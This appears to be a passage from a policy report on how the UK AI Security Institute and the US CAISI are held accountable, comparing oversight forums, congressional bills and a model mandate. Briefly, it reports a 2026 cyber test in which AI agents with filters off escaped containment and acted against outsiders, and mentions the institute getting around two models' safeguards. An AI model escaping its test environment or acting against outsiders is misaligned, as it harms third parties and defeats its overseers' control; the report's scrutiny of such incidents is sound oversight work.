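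Narayan is the minister responsible for the institute, according to the government's list of ministerial duties. Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, is the senior minister in the office where the new AI Taskforce sits. Narayan had the same responsibility in the science department from September 2025, according to the government's page for that post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*. A committee can therefore question one person about the institute's work before and after the break-up, which is unusual in a reorganisation.

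Responsibility for related subjects is more scattered. General AI policy belongs to Narayan's other department, the business department. If a committee asked whether the institute should have a legal right to test models, the officials who would probably have to draft the law would be in a different department from those who knew how voluntary access had worked. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) questioned how much of this Narayan would oversee from day to day. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, made a similar complaint in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* and urged Burnham to define responsibilities more clearly.

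The break-up also made part of Kyle's explanation out of date. Kyle had handed the work on bias to programmes in the science department, which no longer exists. Neither the fact sheet nor Narayan's list of duties mentions bias or AI assurance. Civil servants may well be continuing the work, but a committee would now have to ask where.

The July documents did not add or remove any of the institute's goals. An evaluator should start a new period on the timeline because the institute now has a new home in government alongside different bodies, but should keep judging it by its existing mission. One of those bodies, the AI Taskforce, has a remit to transform public services and unlock growth, and it could be tempted to play down a test result that made ministers hesitate to use a model. There is no sign of this so far, and the institute's blunt letter to Burnham in November suggests the opposite.

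### Redirection without scrutiny, or expertise that survives

Neither legislature voted on any of the changes to the institutes' mandates. Both governments could act alone because no statute prevented it, not because the mandates were vague. Biden's order contained many specific tasks with deadlines, yet Trump revoked it in a day. The institute outlived the order even though its goals were much vaguer. A precise mandate on a web page would have been just as easy to replace as a vague one.

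The vague mission made the changes harder to see. "Minimise surprise" fits almost any list of risks, so Kyle could describe a narrower remit as what the institute had always done. Readers can check that claim only because the founding paper also contained a specific list, which included bias, that they can compare with the letter to Onwurah.

On another reading, a loose mandate lets useful expertise survive a change of government, and the American case is good evidence for this. In 2025 the new administration had little interest in AI safety, but a year later it wanted advanced models tested, and it already had a team with working relationships at the leading companies. By July 2026, according to Johnson, the White House was treating CAISI as a key judge of which models marked a leap in dangerous abilities. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to establish CAISI in law, said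 it had kept "many of the same functions" under both presidents. A narrower mandate tied to Biden's priorities would have made the institute easier to close.

How much expertise survived is less certain. The Associated Press reported departures from the centre, and a team with no permanent head and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget is fragile. The UK institute has done better. Leung, who helped to build it, is still there, and in November 2026, when it was serving its third prime minister, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described it as an internationally recognised centre of expertise.

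Other causes may explain the institutes' survival just as well as loose wording does. The institutes are cheap, and the companies they test often like them. OpenAI, for example, asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

On balance, the evidence favours the second reading on whether expertise survives, and a weaker version of the first on accountability. Loose goals helped the institutes last, but also made it easier for ministers to change direction without explaining why. An explanation would have taken little effort. Kyle gave most of one in a two-page letter, though it came late and included a doubtful history, and the government still got the narrower institute it wanted. Lutnick's department could have covered individual rights in a paragraph.

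## Who can demand answers, and what follows

A government can avoid explaining a change to an institute's goals until someone with the power to demand a reason asks for one. Ministers, parliamentary committees, auditors, inspectors general, information commissioners and courts can all question an AI safety institute, but they apply different standards, few of which concern whether AI has become safer.

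### What each forum can do

| Forum | What it can compel | Standard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Almost any document or task | The government's current priorities | Change of budget, remit, host or leadership |
| Parliamentary committee | Documents and witnesses, though seldom by force | Whatever its members choose | Public criticism and a formal reply |
| Auditor | The records an audit needs | Proper spending and value for money | Report to parliament, with follow-up |
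| Inspector general (US) | Agency records, and outsiders' documents by subpoena | Waste, fraud, abuse and mismanagement | Report to Congress; referral to prosecutors |
| Information commissioner (UK) | Release of existing documents | Whether a legal exemption applies | Order to disclose |
| Court | Evidence relevant to a case | Whether the body broke the law | Cancelled decision or damages |

Ministers have the strongest powers but little reason to use them in public. Kanishka Narayan can ask for the institute's test results at any time, but he also has to defend the institute in Parliament, so he would have to answer for any failing he exposed.

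Committees have wide formal powers, but enforcement is weak. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists powers to require documents, examine witnesses and appoint specialist advisers. In 2019 the House of Commons formally admonished Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to give evidence to a committee, but less than four months later he was the prime minister's chief adviser. Civil servants normally attend, but government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules requires them to speak on behalf of their ministers. If a committee asked the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, whether it needed a legal right to test models, he would have to give the government's view or refer the question to Narayan.

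#### Auditors

The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending for Parliament, has a legal right to the documents it reasonably needs. It examines economy, efficiency and effectiveness, but the National Audit Act 1983 does not let it question the merits of a department's policy objectives. A vague mandate is therefore a bigger problem for an auditor than for a committee of MPs. MPs can decide for themselves that the institute should prevent attacks, but an auditor has to take as given "minimise surprise" or one of the clearer aims ministers have since stated.

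The office reports to the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which questions the accounting officer, the civil servant personally responsible for a department's spending. The institute's accounting officer should now be Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary.

The office also audits departments' accounts every year, but is unlikely to examine the institute closely when it does. An auditor would typically tolerate total errors of around 1% in accounts like the science department's, or about £155 million on its £15.5 billion of spending. The institute's yearly budget is less than half that amount.

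Audit offices have published several reports on AI, but none of the best-known ones set out to judge an AI safety institute. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) surveyed 87 public bodies and found that 37% had deployed AI. The European Court of Auditors reported that year on the EU's efforts to raise investment in AI. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checked 13 requirements on management and staffing in Joe Biden's executive order on AI and found that agencies had met them all. The GAO's task was fairly easy because the order specified what agencies had to do and by when.

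An independent audit of the UK institute would be valuable because much of the evidence for its success comes from the government. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the science department's own annual report for their claim that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models.

#### Inspectors general, information requests and courts

Most large American agencies have an inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency who also reports to Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general covers NIST, which includes the American institute. Staff can complain to an inspector general in confidence, which could help answer the unresolved question of whether the White House delayed or altered any of the institute's findings. But inspectors general have little job security. Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen in his first week back in office, and a judge who later found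 the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them. Britain has no close equivalent, because its internal auditors report to the management of the department they examine.

Anyone can make an information request to the UK institute, because it is part of a government department. The law exempts information whose release would harm national security or commercial interests. It also exempts anything from the intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, with which the institute works closely. The Information Commissioner decides whether the government must release a document but does not judge the quality of the work it describes. The most promising requests would ask for totals and dates, such as how many models the institute asked to test and how many times companies refused.

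Courts are the least useful forum for judging performance. In judicial review, an English court asks whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. It needs a decision to review, and the institute makes no binding ones. People harmed by its testing might be able to sue for damages, but the case would concern their losses, not the institute's mission. Courts matter more for the EU's AI Office, because companies can challenge its fines before the EU's Court of Justice, but those companies would be more likely to argue that the Office had done too much than too little.

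### What Parliament asked in 2026

In four episodes between September and November, MPs had a chance to examine the institute's work but mostly examined the government's lack of power over AI companies.

| Episode | On the institute's own work | On the government's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Science committee's letter, 4 September | No questions | Are reporting rules and voluntary commitments adequate? |
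| Business committee's hearing, 13 October | How do companies work with the institute? | How and when will the government act? |
| *Guardrails for growth*, 18 November | Praise for its work and staff | Ten gaps, including access to models and a power to stop releases |
| Byrne's questions to the Prime Minister, 30 November | No questions | How will Britain improve its defences, and will companies accept new principles? |

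The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan four questions about the Hugging Face hack and four about ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both jobs. Chi Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made of this conflict of interest, how it would stop commercially valuable information from leaking, and when a conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step back from particular decisions. The committee asked nothing similarly demanding about how the institute was run.

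The business committee wrote to Narayan about regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, enclosing a newspaper article he had written and committing to no specific measure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gives sample questions for the October hearing, all about rules for companies, such as whether testing before release should be compulsory.

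The schedule in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) put the institute on the last of three panels, where De Zoete appeared with Little and a senior official from the business department. Geoffrey Irving, a witness on the first panel, was well placed to discuss how the institute worked because he had been its chief scientist and no longer had to speak for a minister. In his published comments on the hearing, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, criticised the technology companies but not the institute, and reported officials' admission that the government had not decided how or when to act.

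In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" and wanted the government to protect the institute's access to models and its ability to recruit. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) reports that a peer described such a disagreement in June. The peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that the company had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay a launch. The episode still reflects well on the institute's performance, because it found the weaknesses before release.

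The institute's letter served as evidence about AI at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other committees question the prime minister. Andy Burnham read parts of it aloud and called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He proposed four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. For independent verification, independent experts, possibly based inside the companies, would check whether developers were managing their risks. That could give the institute much more responsibility, which would make it more important for somebody to check the institute too.

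### Whether a missing standard explains the choice of questions

One explanation for this pattern is that the institute's mandate does not define success, so MPs had nothing to measure it against. Some evidence supports this. In October 2025 an MP asked the government to assess how compulsory testing would affect the risk to the public, and Narayan's reply included the number of models tested so far. In March 2026 Narayan was asked whether the institute's risk modelling was adequate, and described the institute's role. With a stated measure of results, both replies would have looked plainly incomplete.

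Committees have also asked harder questions when they had a standard to apply. Onwurah's questions about Clifford drew on ordinary expectations about conflicts of interest. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the science committee found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. The committee could identify this shortfall because the government had stated that testing was one of the institute's functions. It put the responsibility on the developers and asked the next government to identify any that had refused access.

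But MPs also did not take up a case in which they had a usable standard. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The cause was the cyber test in which AI agents, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, acted against outsiders. Narayan told Parliament on 7 September that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute planned to introduce active monitoring after the incident.

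A committee could have asked why a government body that tests dangerous AI did not already have such monitoring. The institute might have had a good answer, since the National Cyber Security Centre published its practical advice on AI agents only in August. Narayan mentions an investigation by the institute but none by an outsider. The science committee sent its letter three days before Narayan's statement, so Onwurah may not have known about the incident. Byrne's committee had more time because its hearing was five weeks later.

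Parliament did show an interest in the institute's own conduct in 2024, when the mandate was just as vague. That year a House of Lords committee asked for stronger governance and transparency measures at the institute to guard against regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it oversees. The law firm Burges Salmon lists this among the committee's ten core recommendations.

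Other explanations fit 2026 at least as well. The Commons appointed Byrne's committee to examine the business department's spending, administration and policy, but the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, which a different committee has traditionally scrutinised. Byrne's committee could invite de Zoete, but auditing his work was not its job. MPs also had good reason to think that the institute's lack of powers was the more urgent problem, after AI agents escaped from tests over the summer. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, reached a similar view in July, when it praised the government institute's technical ability but criticised its reliance on companies' cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

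The lack of a standard probably explains why ministers gave weak answers better than it explains why MPs asked the questions they did. Ministers could reply with activity counts because nobody had set a target, but MPs could still have asked about the July incident. A clearer mandate would help a committee that had already decided to examine the institute, but it might not persuade a busy committee to do so.

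The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and gave particular attention to equality and discrimination. Peter Kyle had removed bias from the institute's work the year before. The government has to reply to the report, but the institute no longer has any reason to answer questions about bias.

### Koppell's "multiple accountabilities disorder"

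Answering to many forums can cause problems. In *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005), the political scientist Jonathan Koppell argued that people use the word "accountability" for five different things, and that an organisation trying to satisfy all of them may satisfy nobody. He called this "multiple accountabilities disorder".

| Sense of accountability | Koppell's question, in brief | For the UK institute |
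|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Did it reveal the facts about its performance? | It withholds sensitive results |
| Liability | Did it face consequences? | Its promised funding depended on need, not results |
| Controllability | Did it do what its political masters wanted? | Burnham wants details of standards within two weeks |
| Responsibility | Did it follow the rules? | The July incident raised doubts about its security practice |
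| Responsiveness | Did it meet the expectations of those it serves? | Companies want discretion, and the public wants warnings |

Koppell's example was ICANN, the non-profit that manages the internet's domain names. It needed the support of the US Commerce Department, which had authority over it, and of the businesses and internet users its rules affected. An organisation in that position may do what its political overseers want one month and try to please its users the next. It can also focus on one kind of accountability when its critics want another. For example, ICANN could have published every document it had and still angered businesses that disliked its decisions.

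The UK institute faces similar conflicts. If it found a serious weakness in a new model and the company was slow to repair it, ministers would expect a private warning, while MPs might expect a public one. The company could respond to a public warning by refusing access to its next model, which would leave ministers and MPs knowing less. During the autumn dispute over access, the institute also had to consider the wishes of a foreign government to which it had no duty to answer.

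There is some evidence that these pressures affect what the institute does. It chose not to compare named companies in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which protects its relationships with them but makes it harder for the public to tell which models are safest. Its slow reply to Byrne may be another example. His request came in the month of the testing incident, and the institute may have put the investigation first, though it could also have been disorganised.

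The evidence does not show that the institute has the disorder. The Prime Minister and the business committee both praised it in November 2026, whereas ICANN drew criticism from all sides. The institute also publishes unflattering findings about named models, so it has not simply given in to the companies. The risk would grow if the institute gained the power to block a model's release, because companies would have more reason to lobby ministers against it and challenge it in court.

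### The case for secrecy, and how to scrutinise secret work

The institute has good reasons to keep some information private. It sometimes tests models with safety filters switched off, so a full transcript could contain instructions for an attack. Companies share unreleased models partly because they trust the institute not to reveal them to competitors. Publishing the test questions would let developers train models to pass them, which would make the tests useless. Officials are also likely to give ministers blunter advice in private.

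These arguments justify withholding specific details, but not whole subjects. For example, the yearly totals of reported and repaired weaknesses, suggested earlier, would not help an attacker. The institute has already published an embarrassing account of its own security failure. Secrecy can also hide poor work. If the institute missed a dangerous ability in a model, the public would probably learn of it only if someone used that ability to cause harm.

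#### Closed sessions and other methods

A Commons committee can take evidence in private and publish a transcript with passages removed, without any new law. Byrne's committee had already scheduled 45 minutes in private before its public hearing in October. But MPs do not normally have security clearance, so officials may still hold back the most sensitive findings. Members also cannot use what they heard in private to criticise a minister in public.

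The Intelligence and Security Committee would be better suited to scrutinising classified material. Its members come from both Houses of Parliament, and it oversees MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. An agreement with the prime minister extends its remit to some security work elsewhere in government, including parts of the Cabinet Office. Burnham and the committee could add the institute's security work to that agreement without legislation. The committee is not fully independent, because the prime minister sees its reports first and can have sensitive passages removed. It has also complained for years that governments have failed to update the agreement as security work spread to other departments.

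A third method is to let a reviewer with clearance inspect the records and publish a short conclusion. The National Audit Office already audits the intelligence agencies' accounts, so it has staff who can handle such material. A reviewer could check the institute's speed, accuracy and repair figures suggested earlier and report whether they are correct, without identifying any model. For factual questions, this would work better than a closed hearing, because a reviewer can read hundreds of files, while a committee usually relies on what witnesses choose to tell it.

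Whoever publishes a redacted report should also make clear how much is missing. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an assessment of how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed this, so readers knew they could not fully check the conclusion, and Byrne could raise the redactions with Burnham. The institute could likewise state in its own reports how many findings it had left out, why, and who outside the institute had seen them.

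## Deciding how precise a mandate should be, and writing it

A clearer mandate makes it easier for a committee to examine an institute, but some scholars have argued that mandates should be less precise when the subject is new or disputed, and AI safety is both. Anyone drafting a mandate has to decide which parts to specify and which to leave to the people who will do the work.

### The case for vagueness, and its risks

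The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984) that people are often vague on purpose, and that this can be sensible. A broad statement lets people with different views share an aim without agreeing on every detail, which Eisenberg called "unified diversity". It also lets an organisation change what it does without rewriting its stated purpose. A drawback is that leaders can later deny they meant what others understood.

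In *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), the political scientist Richard Matland sorted policies by how vague they are and how much people disagree about them, and argued that a different factor decides the outcome for each combination. The last column applies his scheme to AI safety institutes.

| Policy | Conflict | Matland's term | What mostly decides the outcome | Example at an institute |
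|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Low | Administrative | Resources | Running an agreed set of tests on schedule |
| Clear | High | Political | Power | Making companies hand over their models |
| Vague | Low | Experimental | Local conditions, such as who takes part | Working out how to test AI agents |
| Vague | High | Symbolic | Strength of local coalitions | Studying bias when parties disagree about what it is |

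Matland thought a vague goal could be useful when nobody knows how to reach it, because teams can try different methods and learn from the results. A rule that made them all work the same way would stop that learning. But a vague goal can also become a political fight, in which the side with more influence decides what the goal means. Roughly this happened with bias in AI systems in Britain and the United States, where the subject was removed from each institute's work after a change of government.

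Loose wording can win votes, as Lowi argued, and H.R. 9363, a bill to put the US institute into law, is an example. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the bill's sponsor offered to the House science committee in June 2026, would have the centre both measure the risks of AI and support continued American leadership in it. A Republican who wants to beat China and a Democrat who worries about dangerous models can each vote for that, but the vote may not settle their disagreement. If an honest test makes an American company look bad, the director must choose between the two aims, and will probably choose the one the current administration prefers. Ranking the goals would settle this in advance, though the bill might lose some votes.

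Vagueness also lets a body keep up with a fast-moving technology. A precise definition can go out of date quickly, and the one in the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* probably will. The draft, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is easy to check, but if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, dangerous models will fall below the threshold. H.R. 9363, which Obernolte also sponsors, instead gives the centre 180 days to publish its own definition of the systems it covers and lets it update the definition later.

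This approach risks letting the body narrow its job without anyone noticing. For example, a new definition that left out models anyone can download would immediately cut the centre's workload. Congress could keep the flexibility and remove most of the risk by requiring the centre to publish a reason with every change to the definition.

The third argument is that specialists know better than legislators which tests are worth running. This is usually true, and a law that listed the tests would also show developers what to prepare for. But a vague mandate doesn't protect specialists, because it gives discretion to whoever has the most power over the institute. In a small institute inside a government department, that is rarely the scientists. When officials told CAISI to pause its public reports in June 2026, its staff could cite no text that gave them a right to publish. A law could protect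 scientists better by letting ministers choose what the institute studies but forbidding them to change its findings.

### ARIA, a body with freedom written into law

Britain has already given one public research body wide freedom by statute. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 created ARIA, which funds ambitious research, and the government gave it an initial £800 million. The Act lists nearly all of ARIA's functions as things it "may" do, such as carry out research, pay others to do it or share the results. ARIA's main duty is to have regard to benefiting the UK through economic growth, scientific innovation or quality of life, which the Act does not rank. The agency may also give particular weight to projects that could bring large benefits but will probably fail. The procedure used earlier to score mandates ignores anything a body "may" do, so it leaves hardly anything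 in ARIA's mandate to score.

Parliament protected this freedom. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and they can give it directions only on grounds of national security. But they appoint its chair and set the conditions of its grant.

ARIA still answers to several bodies. It must give ministers the information they ask for. The head of the National Audit Office audits its accounts, which go to Parliament with an annual report. The Commons science committee can question its leaders, and in 2021, before the agency existed, called the idea a brand in search of a product. ARIA's largest exemption is from freedom of information law. Ministers argued that requests would burden a small team, and campaigners replied that a body with this much discretion needed more openness than most. People can still request information about ARIA from its sponsoring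 department and the universities it funds.

The science committee needed only ordinary conflict-of-interest rules to ask about the ARIA chair's new job at Anthropic. Judging whether ARIA has spent its money well is much harder, and its riskier projects may take most of a decade to show results.

ARIA's managers do set precise aims for individual programmes. Each programme's director publishes a thesis explaining what the programme is trying to do and why others have not done it. The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, for example, set out to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. Outsiders cannot say what ARIA as a whole must achieve, but they can compare a programme's results with its thesis.

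An AI safety institute could copy only part of ARIA's model. Freedom to fail suits an institute's exploratory research but not its warnings. A research funder can accept nine failed projects if the tenth is a breakthrough, but an institute that catches only one danger in ten has done its job badly. ARIA also has its own board and legal identity, which help it resist pressure and which an institute within a ministry lacks.

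### H.R. 9363 and the US institute

H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would limit the executive branch's freedom to change the American institute without asking Congress. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026 with four cosponsors, including Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat.

#### What the bill would require

The commerce secretary would have 60 days to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The drafters seem to have been in a hurry, because a clause at the end of the committee text uses a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

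The director would have seven duties:

1. Evaluate and improve the security of AI systems against misuse, including seven named threats such as tampering and data leaks.
2. Set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with companies outside hostile countries.
3. Test AI systems from the United States and from hostile countries.
4. Support NIST's laboratories in writing voluntary standards.
5. Check whether companies are adopting those standards, and what stops them.
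6. Compare American progress in AI with that of hostile countries.
7. Take any other action needed for the centre's work.

Most of these duties specify a recognisable action and its object, so the bill would reduce directive ambiguity compared with the 2024 strategic vision. But the last duty lets the director add almost anything related to risk or American leadership. The bill does not rank the duties by importance or set a measure of success for any of them.

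The secretary would have three months to appoint a director with relevant experience. The director would be entitled to join any White House interagency process on AI policy and could send advice straight to the National Security Council. The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The centre would have no power to regulate, and no government could regulate companies using information they had given the centre.

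The bill also says the secretary "may" study whether the centre should become a separate agency of the Commerce Department, with more money or new powers. The study is optional, so a secretary who didn't want an answer could skip it.

Each year the secretary would have to send two congressional committees a report containing the centre's budget, an account of staff shortages, an assessment of new AI abilities that could affect national security, and a description of "any goals, priorities, and metrics" for the centre's work. The word "any" weakens the last item, because a centre without metrics would have nothing to describe. The secretary also would not have to report results against the previous year's metrics or publish the report. The committees would still be better off than they are now, because they could see in writing if the centre had no metrics.

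The whole section would expire five years after becoming law. That would force Congress to reconsider the centre, though the bill does not require an independent evaluation first. The section could also expire before its funding ends, because the bill provides money through fiscal year 2032, which ends in September of that year, but a law enacted in January 2027 would expire in January 2032. Even then, the centre might not close, since the Commerce Department created it in 2023 without a law and could keep it running that way.

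Had the bill been law in 2025 and 2026, it would have given the institute valid instructions during the months when it was working from the vision of officials who had left, and it would have made the renamings harder. It would not have prevented the pause in public reports, because the director "may" publish test results but does not have to. It would have done little about the lack of a permanent director after Chris Fall resigned, because its three-month deadline applies only to the first appointment.

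The confidentiality clause could make publication harder than it is today, because information a company provides could not become public without the company's consent. The drafters did not settle whether this covers the centre's own findings about a model the company supplied. If it does, a company could stop the centre from publishing an embarrassing result.

#### The committee stage

The House science committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in late June. The committee says members added work on standards for AI agents, research into how AI models reach their outputs, and an assessment of trends in AI that does AI research by itself. All three are reasonable subjects for the centre, but members lengthened its list of tasks without increasing its budget or saying what it should do first.

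The committee left the authorisation at $20 million a year, a ceiling that Congress does not have to meet when it later decides what to spend. The amount is twice the centre's funding for 2026 but about a quarter of the UK institute's yearly budget.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for so many responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it, along with another that would have lifted the limit of 15 experts. He said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money" CAISI needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for a full House vote. The chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, suggested that the centre might need even more than the amendments proposed. But he said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at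 Full Committee Markup* that the committee should not authorise the centre in a way that harmed the bill's chances.

Obernolte had a point, because the cost of testing depends on how many powerful models companies release and how long their agents can work. But part of the uncertainty came from the bill. If Congress had asked the centre to test, for example, 20 leading models a year and report on each within two weeks, officials could have estimated the staff and computing it needed, which they cannot do for a goal like supporting American leadership. By leaving out such targets, the committee also made it harder to argue for the larger budget that its chairman and the bill's sponsor both wanted.

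#### Two other texts

Two other texts in Congress would put the institute into law. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), in the Senate in February with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper. The Great American draft, dated 2 June, is much broader and also covers state laws, workers and cyber-security.

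| | H.R. 9363, committee text | S. 3952 | Great American draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Three activities | Help others develop voluntary best practices | Five purposes |
| Tasks | 7, plus the committee's additions | 17 | 27 |
| Money for the centre | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | No figure | $100m a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Yearly report to Congress | Includes any goals and metrics | Covers what outside partners contributed | Includes any goals and metrics |
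| Expiry | After 5 years | None for the centre | After 3 years |

S. 3952 has the clearest mission, since the centre would have one aim. But the centre's 17 functions go well beyond that aim, and include listing occupations that need AI training and examining how AI could help the government fight fraud. The yearly report would summarise the work of a consortium of companies, universities and other partners, so Congress could learn little from it about the centre itself.

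In a separate section of S. 3952, the senators wrote an evaluation clause for a different programme, which would set up shared facilities for testing AI. Officials would have to develop metrics for the programme, evaluate it within three years and send Congress the results, and the programme would end after seven years. The officials running it would do the evaluating, and the metrics concern partnerships and the use of AI, not safety. Even so, the clause requires more than the senators asked of the centre, and they could apply it to the centre with a few changes.

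S. 3952 has a stricter confidentiality rule than H.R. 9363. Each company would decide which of its information is confidential, and only that company and the centre could see it. Read literally, the rule could shut out an auditor or an inspector general, although a court might not read it that way.

In the Great American draft, the centre would be close to a regulator. It would license private auditors of AI developers, review their findings and refer suspected violations to the Attorney General. These powers help to explain the larger budget, and they would also call for stronger scrutiny than a centre that only runs tests would need. The length of the list of duties has already caused mistakes. One item in the yearly report refers to duty G for a list of "strategic bottlenecks", but duty G is about simulated attacks on AI systems. Obernolte and Trahan could easily correct this, but it suggests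 how hard it will be to keep track of 27 duties.

#### What has happened since

None of the three had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9363 has gone furthest. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of them had reached the House floor, and there has been no sign of a vote on H.R. 9363 since.

S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when Young introduced it, and the bill tracker PolicySoup still listed it there in July (*Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*). The committee had approved a 2024 version that would have put the institute into law under its original name, according to *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The Office of Sen. Todd Young (2026) stated that the new version reflected Donald Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's rebranding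 of the institute. The bill is probably an example of the technique Eisenberg describes, since it kept its title and much of its sponsorship while its purpose changed with the administration.

Democrats objected to Obernolte and Trahan's draft because it overrode state laws, and Republicans because it regulated companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its sponsors then moved some of it into separate bills. H.R. 9363 covers the centre, and the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, covers audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from the larger draft, and *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists Trahan among its five original cosponsors. In August, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam wanted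 a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face hack, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The clauses on the centre won a unanimous vote once the package was split and the dispute over state laws was in a different bill. Vague wording is one way to get a coalition to agree, and another is to take the disputed subject out and argue about it separately.

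The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then dies. The sponsors would have to start again unless leaders attach the text to a larger bill in December. Democrats will control the next House, and Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wanted the new majority to take up the subject. On 2 December, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argued in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, must act. A new bill would at least need to update the centre's name, because none of the three texts uses the one the administration gave it in November.

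### A model mandate

The safest things to fix in a mandate are those a later minister might want to change quietly, such as the purpose, the order of the goals and the duty to publish. Details that staff will learn more about, such as which tests to run and what number to aim for, can change every year as long as the changes are public. The draft below applies this to an imaginary institute opening in 2027. Parliament would put all six clauses in a statute, and the institute would publish its targets separately.

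1. **Purpose.** The Institute tests advanced AI systems so that ministers and developers learn of serious dangers in time to act.
2. **Goals.** In order of priority, the Institute must (a) warn ministers in writing of serious dangers from AI before they cause harm, (b) report serious weaknesses to the developers of AI systems and check whether they have repaired them, and (c) publish test methods that outside experts can repeat. Where goals conflict, the earlier one comes first. The Institute may spend up to a fifth of its budget on research of its own choice.
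3. **Targets.** By 31 March each year, the Institute must publish one or two targets for each goal, with a measure of results, the latest figure and a deadline. It must also publish its definition of "serious".
4. **Explanations.** If the Institute misses, changes or drops a target, or changes its definition of "serious", it must publish the reason within 30 days. For a change, it must show the old and new wording together. If a minister asked for the change, the minister must explain it to parliament.
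5. **Review.** By 31 December 2030, a reviewer appointed by the national auditor must report to parliament on how well the Institute has met its goals, and whether to keep, change or close it. The reviewer must not have worked for the Institute, its host department or an AI developer in the previous five years. The minister must reply within 60 days.
6. **Secret results.** The Institute may withhold details that would help an attacker, reveal a trade secret or harm national security. It must publish how many findings it has withheld on each ground, keep them for ten years and show them to an inspector with security clearance. The national auditor appoints the inspector, who must report every year on whether the Institute's reasons were sound. No company may prevent the Institute from disclosing that it tested a system, or that the company refused access.

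| Clause | Ambiguity it reduces | What it leaves open on purpose | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission | Which systems count as advanced | Staff call almost any project a test |
| Goals | Directive and priority | How to test, and a fifth of the budget | Staff send ministers constant warnings |
| Targets | Evaluative | The numbers and the meaning of "serious" | Managers choose targets they have nearly met |
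| Explanations | Evaluative, when targets change | Whether a reason is good enough | Managers reuse the same vague excuse |
| Review | Evaluative, over several years | The standard for closing the Institute | Managers save good news for 2030 |
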